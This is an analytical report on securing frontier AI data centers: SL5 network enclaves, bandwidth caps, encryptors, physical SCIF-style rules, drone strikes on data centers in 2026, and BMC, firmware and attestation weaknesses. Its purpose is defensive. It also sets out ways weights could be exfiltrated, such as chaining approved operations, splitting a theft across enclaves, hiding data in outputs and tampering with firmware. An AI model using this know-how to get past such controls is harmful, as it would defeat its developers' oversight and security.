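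The SL5 draft is much more specific on the network:

| Question | NIST's SP 800-239 draft | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| May the network connect to the outside? | Yes, through the access zone | No |
| May the public use models on it? | Yes, through the AI gateway | No |
| Is there a limit on outgoing data? | Optional, for some high-security sites | Required around the weights, enforced by hardware |
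| Which code may run next to the weights? | No specific rule | Only code that has passed tests and carries a valid signature |
| How should separate sites connect? | Describes the danger but sets no rule | Through two encryptors from different suppliers |

The two documents have different purposes. NIST's document is a threat analysis for all kinds of AI data centers, and Guo and Tomlinson describe it as groundwork for later guidelines. It leaves buildings, power, cooling, supply chains and staff to a related effort. Developers can use it to check for threats they have overlooked, but an assessor couldn't use it to pass or fail anyone.

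### The SL5 network, step by step

The SL5 design of Thiergart and colleagues starts with an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. The gap surrounds the whole SL5 network, which can extend over several data centers and offices. A researcher in San Francisco could work with a model in Texas without using the internet, as long as the San Francisco office met the same strict building rules. Software screens outside data in a physically separate staging area before it enters the network.

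This network contains weight enclaves, isolated zones that hold only the systems that handle the weights directly to train the model, run it, adjust it for new tasks or study its internal workings. Everything else stays outside, including researchers' workstations and less sensitive models, so an intruder who takes over a workstation still has a second boundary to cross. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

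Only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and the machines refuse any program without a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding there, which will annoy researchers used to changing a few lines and seeing the result at once. Thiergart and colleagues set no time limit for testing and signing. Researchers may put up with an hour's wait, but they will look for ways around the process if it takes a week.

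To allow fast work outside the enclave, the draft lets AI models that design and carry out experiments run unreviewed code in confined, low-privilege environments on the wider SL5 network. The model itself stays in the enclave and sends out its instructions.

Even with signing, an attacker may be able to combine approved operations in a harmful way. For example, one approved operation might read part of the weights into memory and another might write memory contents to a log. Each is harmless alone, but in sequence they leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having firmware check that operations run in an approved order, or merging operations into larger units that the developer has checked as a whole.

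Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryptors in series, made by different companies. If one manufacturer has made a mistake, or a foreign agency has tampered with its products, the other company's device still protects the traffic from a spy who taps the cable. The idea comes from the National Security Agency's "Rule of Two" for protecting classified information with commercial products.

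A further rule on cables is hard to reconcile with this. All enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if encrypted, must travel in a protected distribution system, meaning hardened pipes with alarms. The draft's overview presents these pipes as a measure for nearby connections. Taken literally, however, the rule would also cover a model's answer sent from a Texas enclave to a San Francisco office, and laying alarmed pipe over that distance is impractical. The next version should specify whether the rule applies only within the enclave's own site.

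The last barrier is hardware that limits how many bits can leave the enclave each second through its outbound connection. An intruder who has defeated the access controls and escaped detection still can't send the weights out faster than this limit.

### What a bandwidth cap buys and what it costs

Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that theft would take unacceptably long.

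The 2-trillion-parameter model is 16 trillion bits at one byte per parameter. A 500-token answer is about 16,000 bits, assuming four one-byte characters per token. The table shows what three caps would allow if the connection carried nothing else.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send out the whole model | Written answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 5.4 billion |
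| 16 megabits per second | 11.6 days | 86 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 5.4 million |

Whatever the cap on outbound data, sending one copy of this model uses as much capacity as sending a billion answers. A service with 100 million users who each asked ten questions a day would send a billion answers daily, so its connection would need enough capacity to send out the whole model in a day. Compressing the text would reduce the problem somewhat, but sending images would make it much worse, since a one-megabyte image uses as much capacity as 500 answers.

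Spreading the service over many enclaves doesn't solve the problem. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each is capped at 1 megabit per second, an intruder with access to all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 18.5 days instead of 185.

The SL5 draft avoids this conflict by keeping the public off the network. It is mainly meant for a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more for internal work than for sale. That may be realistic for a newly trained model, but the approach stops working when the developer decides to sell access. The developer must then copy the weights to less protected machines, and a thief will go for the least protected copy.

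Internal work also needs outgoing capacity, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to use less of it. The enclave can send only the model's final answer, without the intermediate reasoning, or combine many results into a summary. The model can also write a high-level plan and leave the detailed work to weaker models outside the enclave.

The times in the table are optimistic for the defender. At the lowest cap, an intruder who could compress the weights to half a byte per parameter would need 93 days instead of 185, and a model a tenth of the size could be stolen in 18.5 days even without compression. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the developer needs, and require other controls for models that aren't.

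A bandwidth cap is also much less effective against distillation. At 1 megabit per second, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint against three Chinese developers could leave an enclave in three days, assuming 500 tokens per answer. An attacker would still have to get them out of the air-gapped network.

A low cap on outbound bandwidth makes monitoring practical. At 1 megabit per second, at most 10.8 gigabytes can leave in a day, and a year's traffic would fit on one large disk. A developer could record all of it and search it repeatedly as detection methods improved, which would be impractical for the traffic between accelerators. The draft asks for this kind of accounting, and for checks on whether someone has hidden data inside innocent-looking outputs. A cap that stretches a theft over half a year is very valuable if those checks can find the theft within a month or two, but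 without them it only delays the loss.

### Training across several sites

A single data center can have too little power, cooling or space for the training a developer wants to do. According to Guo and Tomlinson, Microsoft is therefore connecting data centers in different places with dedicated fiber-optic cables, so that they can train one model together in almost real time. This also lets training continue when one site fails. But it sends internal traffic over long distances, where an attacker could intercept or alter it.

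The SL5 cap would make this kind of training impossible. A full set of gradients has one number for each parameter, so at one byte each it is as large as the model. Under a cap that makes stealing the weights take 185 days, a single exchange of gradients would take just as long. Ordinary training needs an exchange at every step, often within seconds.

Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers move larger amounts of data on encrypted physical media. A courier who delivers one 2-terabyte drive a day moves an average of 185 megabits per second, which is 185 times the lowest cap in the table, but the accelerators would get only one exchange a day.

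The draft gives reinforcement learning as a speculative example. In this form of training, the model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which separate sites can make independently, so a daily exchange of gradients by courier might be enough. Nobody has shown that a frontier model trained this way would be as good as one trained at a single site. A developer could instead try to shrink its gradients 185-fold and send them over the capped connection once a day, but that too might make the model worse.

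Someone who already had an old checkpoint could use gradients stolen from a courier's drives to bring it closer to the current model, so the drives need guards and strong encryption on every trip. Keeping all training at one site avoids these trips but leaves the developer with nowhere to continue if that site loses power or is sabotaged. The single-site rule protects the secrecy of the weights but reduces availability, which Thiergart and colleagues also list as a goal.

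They treat it as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, even with several encryptors in series, and ask for evidence. Developers choosing sites now can't wait for the answer. A company that builds five medium-sized data centers and plans to link them may be unable to adopt SL5 without giving up its training method, while a company with one very large site would have far less to change.

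### RAND's design for running finished models

Inference, or running a trained model, is much easier to isolate than training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities built only for inference. The design divides each facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. A simple diode has a light source at one end of a fiber and a detector at the other, so no software error can reverse the flow of data.

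A data diode on the incoming link would let questions reach the model while preventing the weights from leaving by that link. Answers still need an outgoing link, which can in principle also carry pieces of the weights, so diodes don't replace a cap on outgoing bandwidth. A diode on the outgoing link does prevent an attacker from using that link to send commands into the facility, which is how many intrusions over ordinary two-way connections begin.

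RAND also calls for formal verification of the rules by which the separate parts exchange data. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification in every possible case, while ordinary testing covers only the cases someone tried. The proof doesn't catch errors in the specification itself, and it doesn't cover a bribed guard or a chip that differs from its design. Formal verification is also practical only for small systems, which is one reason RAND would limit the facility to the features it needs.

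The design gives up convenience for security by limiting connections, keeping the software fixed and letting few people in. These restrictions would make it slow to replace the model or repair a flaw, which is a serious drawback when developers release new models every few months. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for a public chatbot.

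The 2026 report finds that SL5 inference facilities can be built today with proven technology. RAND was more pessimistic about SL5 in 2024, but the two views are compatible because the newer design covers a much smaller task, with a finished model, fixed software and few users. The report still urges others to begin detailed design and prototypes, so its finding is an engineering judgment that no attacker has yet tested against a working facility.

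*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a related set of slides by Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026), helps explain why the design is so austere. Comer and Young planned an AI data center to withstand a hostile state. They listed the losses they wanted to prevent and the steps the data center had to perform, then removed every step and feature it could do without. Their data center would have fixed software, no networking, few physical inputs and hardly anyone on site, and its users would accept delays and interruptions.

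Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". If they are right, this is a problem for overlays, which add controls to such systems. A developer could satisfy a long list of added controls and still run millions of lines of code that an attacker can search for flaws. But their approach suits a system whose job seldom changes. Researchers who train frontier models change their methods constantly and could not use a facility with fixed software and no networking. For training, an overlay with a small, strictly controlled enclave is probably the best available compromise. For a finished model with a few trusted users, RAND's approach looks stronger.

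### Encrypted links after December 2026

The SL5 network depends on encryption wherever it leaves a building. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms and reported no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer group of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

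The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so the rule requiring two encryptors may not protect against them. Using products from different manufacturers protects against one company's faulty chip or careless programming, but not against a flaw in an algorithm that both products use. The SL5 draft requires different suppliers but not different algorithms, so a single flaw could defeat both devices at once. The draft also requires government-validated encryptors, but its rules for these links don't require post-quantum algorithms. The next version should require them in at least one of the two devices, and preferably in both.

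An encrypted link normally uses two kinds of cryptography. The devices at each end first agree on a secret key by a public-key method, often RSA or elliptic curves, and then use that key to encrypt the data with a faster cipher such as AES. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. His advice is not an official list, but if it is correct, an attacker could recover the key without breaking the cipher.

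Traffic sent before the switch to new encryptors is also at risk. The NSA advisory that Tsai quotes warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Weights recorded in 2026 and decrypted in 2029 might be of little use, because newer models would have overtaken them. Research methods, passwords and details of the network's design may keep their value longer. New encryptors can't protect data that a spy has already stored, which strengthens the case for keeping weights off long-distance links.

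The rule on signed code may also be vulnerable, since digital signatures often use the same public-key mathematics. An attacker who could forge a developer's signature could make a malicious program look approved. It is unclear from the statement whether signatures are affected, but developers should include them in the switch to new algorithms.

Choosing new algorithms once won't be enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, but they suggest that AI will keep finding such flaws, including in new designs. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that readiness now depends more on being able to replace an algorithm quickly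 than on trusting any single one. For a developer buying encryptors that will stay in place for years, this means asking whether the supplier can change the algorithm without replacing the device.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and their critical systems sooner. Until then, the physical parts of the SL5 design offer protection even if a mathematical discovery breaks every cipher, because bandwidth caps would still limit the flow of data and attackers couldn't tap cables that were never installed.

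## Protecting the building, power and cooling

A cap on outgoing network traffic does not stop someone with physical access to the machines from stealing a model's weights. A 2-trillion-parameter model fits on a single 2-terabyte drive. Carrying that drive out of the building in five minutes would move the weights at an average of 53 gigabits per second, more than 50,000 times the rate allowed by a 1-megabit-per-second cap. Strong encryption would make the drive useless to a thief who did not also have the key.

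### What physical access adds

Someone standing next to a server can swap a cable, probe a chip while it works on unencrypted data, or attach a small device that a software update won't remove. An attacker may not have to enter the building, because suppliers deliver much of its equipment. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the US policy institute IAPS that drew on 21 experts, warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling equipment and power systems before installation.

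A spy nearby can also learn what electronic equipment is doing from the radio waves it gives off and from changes in its power use. The Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* traces the discovery to the Second World War, when engineers at Bell Labs found that their encryption devices revealed message patterns through electromagnetic signals. TEMPEST, once a secret codeword, is now the usual name for both the problem and the measures against it. An eavesdropper would probably look for encryption keys rather than model weights, because keys are only a few hundred or a few thousand bits long, while weights run to terabytes. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, but outside researchers can't easily check because manufacturers keep their designs secret.

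Shutting down the site is easier than either because it doesn't require access to the servers. Transformers, backup generators and cooling units often stand outdoors, and the power lines and water mains run far beyond the fence.

### Rules borrowed from secret rooms

The SL5 draft takes most of its building rules from Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, which governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where US officials and contractors handle secret intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) accompanies the directive. Thiergart and colleagues replace "classified information" with covered models and company secrets, and government clearances with their own vetting tiers.

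The standards divide a site into red and black zones. Any system with a network path to protected information must be in a red zone. A black zone can be in the same building as long as it has no such path. Fences, guarded entrances and controlled areas around the red zone should give guards a chance to catch intruders before they reach it.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone must form a barrier without gaps, even where ducts, pipes and power cables pass through. They must also muffle speech. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block radio and optical signals. Each entrance has an access vestibule that requires more than one proof of identity and has sensors to detect a second person following the first. Only staff in the strictest vetting tier may enter without an escort.

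Sensors must cover every way in and detect movement inside. Guards have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm if protected material is in the open, and 15 minutes if staff lock it in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty. These two limits come from rooms with paper files and safes. A training cluster runs all night and cannot go into a safe, so the 5-minute limit seems to apply. On a large campus, meeting it would require guards on site around the clock. The next version should state whether a locked rack can count as a container.

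To stop signals from leaking, Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding around the red zone and equipment that smooths the power supply, so that nobody can read the computers' activity from the power line. They require all equipment to use cables, and they forbid wireless devices, video conferencing, cameras and microphones. Racks that process covered models need their own shielded enclosures. The draft's rule on alarmed pipes for cables is stricter than the rule for an ordinary SCIF, which needs alarmed pipes only for unencrypted traffic.

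A developer may not have to adopt every part of ICD 705. Which parts it needs depends on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, stolen research and AI systems acting on their own. A developer that starts construction in 2027 will have to guess the answers to several expensive questions the draft leaves open, including how strong the rack shielding must be, whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to separate red zones that share power, cooling or fire suppression. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether it means much for a company's own security chief to certify the facility.

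### What can wait and what can't

Some of these measures are much harder than others to add to a finished building:

| Measure | How hard it is to add later |
|---|---|
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | Very hard, because it means rebuilding around running machines |
| Radio shielding of a whole hall | Very hard, because every duct and pipe opening needs a special design |
| Separate power and cooling for red zones | Hard, and may need new plant and new pipes |
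| Access vestibules | Moderate, if the entrances have enough space |
| Shielded racks | Moderate, at the next change of hardware, if cooling and floor loads allow |
| Alarmed pipes for cables | Moderate within one site |
| Alarm sensors and guards | Fairly easy |
| Removing wireless devices | Easy, if wired replacements exist |

Air ducts are one reason to plan shielding first. A duct through a shielded wall also lets radio waves through, so it needs a waveguide, a set of narrow metal channels that pass air but block the signals. Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* warns that leaving waveguides out of the original design can cause major delays, higher costs or a complete redesign. Adamo builds shielded rooms and benefits from being hired early, but the engineering point is sound. It matters even more in a data center, which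 must move far more heat through its walls than an office does.

The published cost figures are rough. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) estimates that an area that complies with ICD 705 costs several times as much as traditional office space, not counting the extra expense of scarce labor and parts with long delivery times. That multiple can't apply to the total cost of an AI data center, because chips account for much of it. If the building made up a tenth of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, tripling the building's cost would raise the total by about $6.2 billion, or 20 percent.

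### The machines that run the building

ICD 705 was written to protect secrets, and a room can meet it even if the computers inside have no power. The SL5 draft lists availability as a goal, but the three physical controls in its March text cover escorts, vestibules and signal leakage. NIST's catalog has separate controls for emergency power, fire protection and temperature. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 standard on existing government baselines, which should bring in at least some of these controls.

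Operational technology is the set of control systems that run a building's power, cooling and other physical equipment. Its basic component is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads a sensor and opens a valve or starts a pump in response. Supervisory software lets an operator monitor and command many controllers from one screen. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, lists fire suppression, door access, pumps and power distribution among the systems these controllers run in AI data centers.

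Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. At Abilene's 824 megawatts, this heat could bring an Olympic swimming pool from room temperature to boiling in about 17 minutes. If an attacker stops the pumps, the coolant warms, and the chips slow down to limit overheating and then switch off. Losing even one hall can stop the whole training run. Engineers must then restore the cooling, replace damaged parts and restart from the last checkpoint. A patient attacker might instead raise the temperature by a few degrees, so that chips fail more often and the developer blames the manufacturer.

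SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports that the security firm Lava Labs ranks insecure building management systems sixth among ten risks to AI infrastructure. Lava Labs considers such problems generally easier to detect and recover from than tampered firmware, though it notes that densely packed chips are very sensitive to heat. The ranking seems reasonable if the result is a brief shutdown, but it is too optimistic if the heat destroys hardware that takes a year to replace.

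The utilities that supply a data center are often less secure than the data center itself. American Security Project reports that in November 2023, hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over controllers at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced staff to run the system by hand. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the network of the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Neither attack targeted a data center, but a large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, and many of the utilities that supply data centers have very few IT staff.

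An intruder could also use the data center to disrupt the local grid. Starting and stopping work on the chips could make one site's power demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which might set off failures across the grid. A power company therefore has its own reasons to care who can schedule jobs on a training cluster.

Developers can use existing standards for these systems. IEC 62443, an international series for industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones, controls the connections between them, and sets requirements for both operators and equipment makers. NIST's SP 800-82 gives guidance on operational technology and includes an overlay on SP 800-53, so it would fit the SL5 draft's format. The Critical Infrastructure Protection rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory for companies that run the bulk power system but generally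 don't apply to their customers. Buyers could confuse RAND's security levels with those in IEC 62443, which run from 1 to 4. A cooling controller certified to SL4 under IEC 62443 has not been tested against the state attackers that RAND describes.

These standards would work best alongside a strict rule that the building's controls stay in the black zone. Liquid-cooled racks complicate that rule because they have to send temperature readings to the cooling system. A data diode could carry those readings out of the red zone without giving an attacker in the cooling system a way in.

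### Attacks in 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. More than six months later, damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for completing repairs, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some customers' data is permanently lost.

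Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centers in the autumn. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that 100,000 Ukrainian households had their internet disrupted. The operator United DC said a strike on September 23 destroyed its Kyiv site, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes also reported that Russia circulated guidance on defending data centers after drone strikes (*Russia Circulates Data Center Defense Guidance After Drone Strikes*, 2026).

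Ukrainian drones then struck three large data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, within four days. The Sasovo site shut down completely on the night of October 7. Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026) cites monitoring that showed Yandex's network connectivity falling to about 70 percent of normal. Satellite images suggest that the wing housing the data center burned down (Meduza, *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia's biggest data centers*, 2026). The next strike knocked out part of a campus in Kaluga, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* lists at 63 megawatts, and a third halted work at Vladimir. The outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a university research group.

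The three sites held all of Yandex's AI supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), which republishes an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, reports that all three machines are out of service indefinitely. Four specialists told T-invariant that the damage was serious even where the fire did not reach the racks. The halls use outside air for cooling, so fans could have drawn in soot, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit the boards. Cleaning could take months, and replacing the NVIDIA chips could take years because equipment is scarce.

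The soot mechanism is plausible, but the specialists inferred it without an inspection. Yandex has not said whether the supercomputers were damaged, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. The specialists thought liquid cooling would offer better protection in a fire. Developers already choose it for dense racks, so this protection may cost them little extra.

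On October 14, drones hit a data center in Balakovo owned by the bank Sberbank, which reported no disruption. Some commentators attributed this to better protection. The site may also have been running fewer live workloads, since its planned supercomputer was not due to start until 2027.

Attacks in the United States have been much smaller. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, but gives no figures for damage or outages. It also notes that operators have no general duty to report intrusions, so some are probably missing from the public record.

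### What a private standard can do against an army

A company's fence and guards cannot stop a large drone attack. Yandex seems to have had some defenses, because videos show people or automatic turrets firing small arms at the drones. Meduza concludes that defenses at a single site can't repel massed strikes, and that Russia lacks the means to build layered air defenses outside Moscow. None of the three Yandex sites was in the Moscow region.

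Russia's digital ministry responded with written guidance, which is a rare example of a data center standard that takes air attack seriously. EconoTimes describes three tiers, based on what an outage would interrupt:

- **Strategic sites**, where damage could interrupt key government functions for an hour or more. The guidance prefers underground or bunker locations for these.
- **Regional and industry sites**, where important systems could be down for four hours or more.
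- **Corporate sites**, whose loss would badly hurt individual organizations but not the state.

*«Ъ»: в Минцифры согласовали рекомендации по защите центров обработки данных от БПЛА*, from the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, says that Russian guidance on protecting data centers from drones calls for computer halls, cooling and power to survive blast and flying fragments, and for operators to coordinate with the defense ministry and the National Guard. Nikolaev (2026), in *Дата-центры в России разделят на три категории по уровню угроз*, lists anti-drone nets and radio jamming. Industry sources expect the work to raise providers' prices by about 10 percent. The guidance is only a recommendation, but operators have a strong reason to follow it because an August decree lets the Russian state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities.

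The tiers would suit a frontier developer badly. A training cluster might fall into the lowest one because stopping a training run doesn't interrupt any public service, even if a hostile state considers that run the most valuable target in the country. A standard for frontier AI would have to rank sites by their value to an attacker as well as by the harm to the public if they were disrupted.

Location is the strongest protection a developer can choose for itself. Developers could get money, power and permission to build in the Gulf, but the sites there were within range of Iranian drones. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but the Journal reported in September that it still had not signed a lease. A voluntary standard could require a developer to assess military threats before choosing a site and to keep its most capable models out of regions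 that fail the assessment.

Redundancy works well for services and data. Ukraine moved critical government and banking work abroad in 2022, while sanctions and Russia's own policies concentrated Russian systems at home. DIESL gives this as the reason Russia is now more exposed than Ukraine. Redundancy protects training much less. A developer can store a checkpoint at a second site on a few drives, provided it guards the extra copy as carefully as the original. But full fault tolerance, as American Security Project describes it, means duplicating the power, cooling and AI hardware. For a site like Abilene, that would mean spending another $31.2 billion on machines that must stay available for an emergency, when most developers would use them for a second model instead.

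Only governments have air defenses, early warning of an attack and the power to retaliate. A standard can require a developer to agree with governments in advance on whom to call, who will share intelligence about threats and who may order a shutdown, but it can't make a government honor the agreement. American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines the US government's obligations to privately owned American AI sites in other countries.

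### The case for federal rules

The American Security Project argues that protecting AI data centers is too much to leave to companies. The United States recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and assigns each a federal agency to coordinate its protection. AI data centers are not among them, so no agency leads the response when one is attacked, and no general federal rule requires background checks for data center workers. Cloud services that host federal systems must meet physical security requirements, but a private power company or hospital using AI may rely on a data center that meets none of these requirements.

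The proposal would make AI data centers the 17th critical infrastructure sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Federal agencies would set minimum physical and cybersecurity requirements based on a site's size and the sensitivity of its work, and operators would have to report incidents. The president could do this by amending a 2024 memorandum. A new body would coordinate the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centers, which now work largely separately.

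The argument about coordination is strong, since Aliquippa and Littleton show that a data center can lose water or power through a utility it has no authority over. The cost estimate is much weaker. American Security Project wants $2 billion more spent on cyber and physical defenses by 2030, and its source is a property adviser's guide to data center prices. The sum is 0.4 percent of the $500 billion the group wants for additional computing. It might pay for better fences, guards and control systems, but it would cover only about a third of the hypothetical $6.2 billion cost of rebuilding Abilene alone to ICD 705.

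Cost is part of a broader objection that rules for secure rooms (SCIFs) do not scale to sites of hundreds of megawatts. A SCIF may be a single office suite, while Abilene would have about 6,300 racks if each drew 130 kilowatts, along with the pipes, cables and repair visits they need. Shielding only the enclave that holds the model's weights doesn't help much during training, because every chip that trains the model holds part of them, so the enclave takes up most of the site.

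In a 1994 report, the Joint Security Commission, a US government panel, found that physical security for classified material inside the country was "often excessive". It knew of many cases in which cleared staff had taken secrets out, but of no documented case in which a foreign agent had broken into a classified area in the United States. This evidence is old, and the strict rules may have prevented break-ins. Still, it suggests that extra money might do more good if spent on monitoring insiders than on thicker walls.

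The objection applies far more to the SL5 draft than to the American Security Project's proposal, which would set minimum requirements rather than require SCIFs. Thiergart and colleagues partly accept it, suggesting that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and a separate overlay for AI data centers. Vestibules, alarms and guards scale well enough because a site needs them at its entrances, not at every rack. The need for shielding is less certain, because thousands of chips working at once may mask one another's signals, or a single badly designed power supply may leak a key. Developers could measure what their own racks emit before ordering shielding for 6,300 of them.

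## Protecting chips, servers and firmware

Guards and shielded walls don't protect against a flaw that was in a server when it arrived. A developer can vet its staff and inspect its buildings, but it can't see most of what is inside a chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can add a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

### Why hardware is hard to trust

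A single AI server may contain processors from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and boards from other countries, and people at many companies handle the parts before the server reaches a data center. A developer usually can't avoid a supplier it distrusts, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and memory. Because of demand, makers also spend less time on each new product than they used to. Guo and Tomlinson call this supply chain "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured".

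Tampering with firmware is hard to undo. A server has firmware on its motherboard and in its network cards, accelerators and storage controllers. This code runs beneath the operating system, so security software running in the operating system may never detect a malicious change. Erasing the disk and reinstalling everything, the usual remedy for an infected computer, doesn't remove malicious motherboard firmware, because that firmware is stored in a separate memory chip. Guo and Tomlinson note that malicious firmware can survive even when the disk is replaced.

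They add that an attacker can plant such code after renting a whole physical server. The next customer to rent that server could inherit the code, so a developer that rents machines should ask how the owner checks and restores firmware between customers.

### The small computer that controls the server

Most data center servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, or BMC. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the BMC has its own memory and network connection, and gives a technician as much control as a monitor and keyboard plugged into the server. The technician can also remotely switch off the power or replace firmware. Large operators need this because their staff can't walk to every machine that fails.

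The same convenience means that one weakness can affect the whole cluster. NVIDIA's newest racks hold 72 accelerators in 18 trays of four, so a site with about 6,300 such racks, roughly the size of the Abilene site, would have some 113,000 trays. If each tray has its own BMC, most of them probably run the same software, and administrators reach them over a shared management network. An attacker who can exploit one flaw or has one administrator's password might then reach every BMC without touching the fast network between accelerators. The attacker could hide code on a few machines, or corrupt the firmware on every machine at once and stop the cluster for much longer than a power cut would.

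Attackers have already used a flaw of this kind. CVE-2024-54085 let attackers bypass the login of AMI's BMC software, which several server makers build into their products. CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist*.

Server makers offer protections that a standard could require. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists signed firmware, a unique password for each BMC, automatic recovery of damaged firmware, and a block on reinstalling old versions with known flaws. It also cites SP 800-193, NIST's guidelines for firmware that can resist, detect and recover from attacks. But Supermicro notes that not every product has every feature, so a buyer should write the features it needs into the contract.

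The SL5 draft has no control specifically for BMCs, but it is meant to keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the entire host (the server around the accelerator). NVIDIA's accelerators already provide part of this protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode, the accelerators block the BMC's routes to customer data and report only basic information about the card's health. This protects secrets but not availability, because whoever controls the BMC can still turn off the power.

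### From a key in the chip to readable weights

To keep weights safe on a server that may be hostile, the developer has to know that it is sending them to a genuine accelerator running approved firmware. The chain of trust provides this evidence. It starts with a part of the chip that nobody can change after manufacture, called the root of trust, and each stage checks the next:

1. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip with tiny fuses. The host can't read this key, and it serves as the chip's identity.
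2. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. It also records a digital fingerprint of what it loaded, known as a measurement.
3. The developer's key server sends the chip a random number. The chip returns that number with its measurements, signed with a protected key. This is attestation, and the fresh number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.
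4. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. If everything matches, it releases the key for decrypting the weights, in a form that only the approved system can open.
5. The accelerator shuts the host out of part of its memory, decrypts the weights there and does the calculation. It encrypts the results before the host can reach them again.

With thousands of accelerators, the SL5 draft also requires the chips to authenticate one another directly and encrypt everything they exchange.

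Attestation shows that a chip is running approved firmware, but the approved firmware may still have flaws. The developer also has to trust the manufacturer, which signs the firmware and supplies the reference measurements it is checked against. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could make malicious firmware look genuine on every chip of that type.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may also affect attestation, which relies on digital signatures. Unlike a network encryptor, a key fused into a chip can't be replaced, so if its algorithm turned out to be weak, a developer might have to buy new accelerators or stop relying on attestation. Buyers should therefore ask for post-quantum device identities in the next generation of chips.

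### Where the chain breaks

NVIDIA's version depends heavily on the host processor. Hopper and Blackwell, two recent generations of its accelerators, support confidential computing only alongside an Intel or AMD processor with similar protection. That processor runs the driver that sets up the encrypted session. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the design as extending the trusted area from the processor to the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues object that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks therefore rely on the host. They want the accelerator to enforce both, so that even someone with full control of the host couldn't override either.

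Many accelerators now in use seem to lack even the weaker protection. The GB200 systems planned for Abilene pair Blackwell accelerators with NVIDIA's Grace processor, and TechSpot reports that NVIDIA did not offer confidential computing that covered both Grace and the accelerator.

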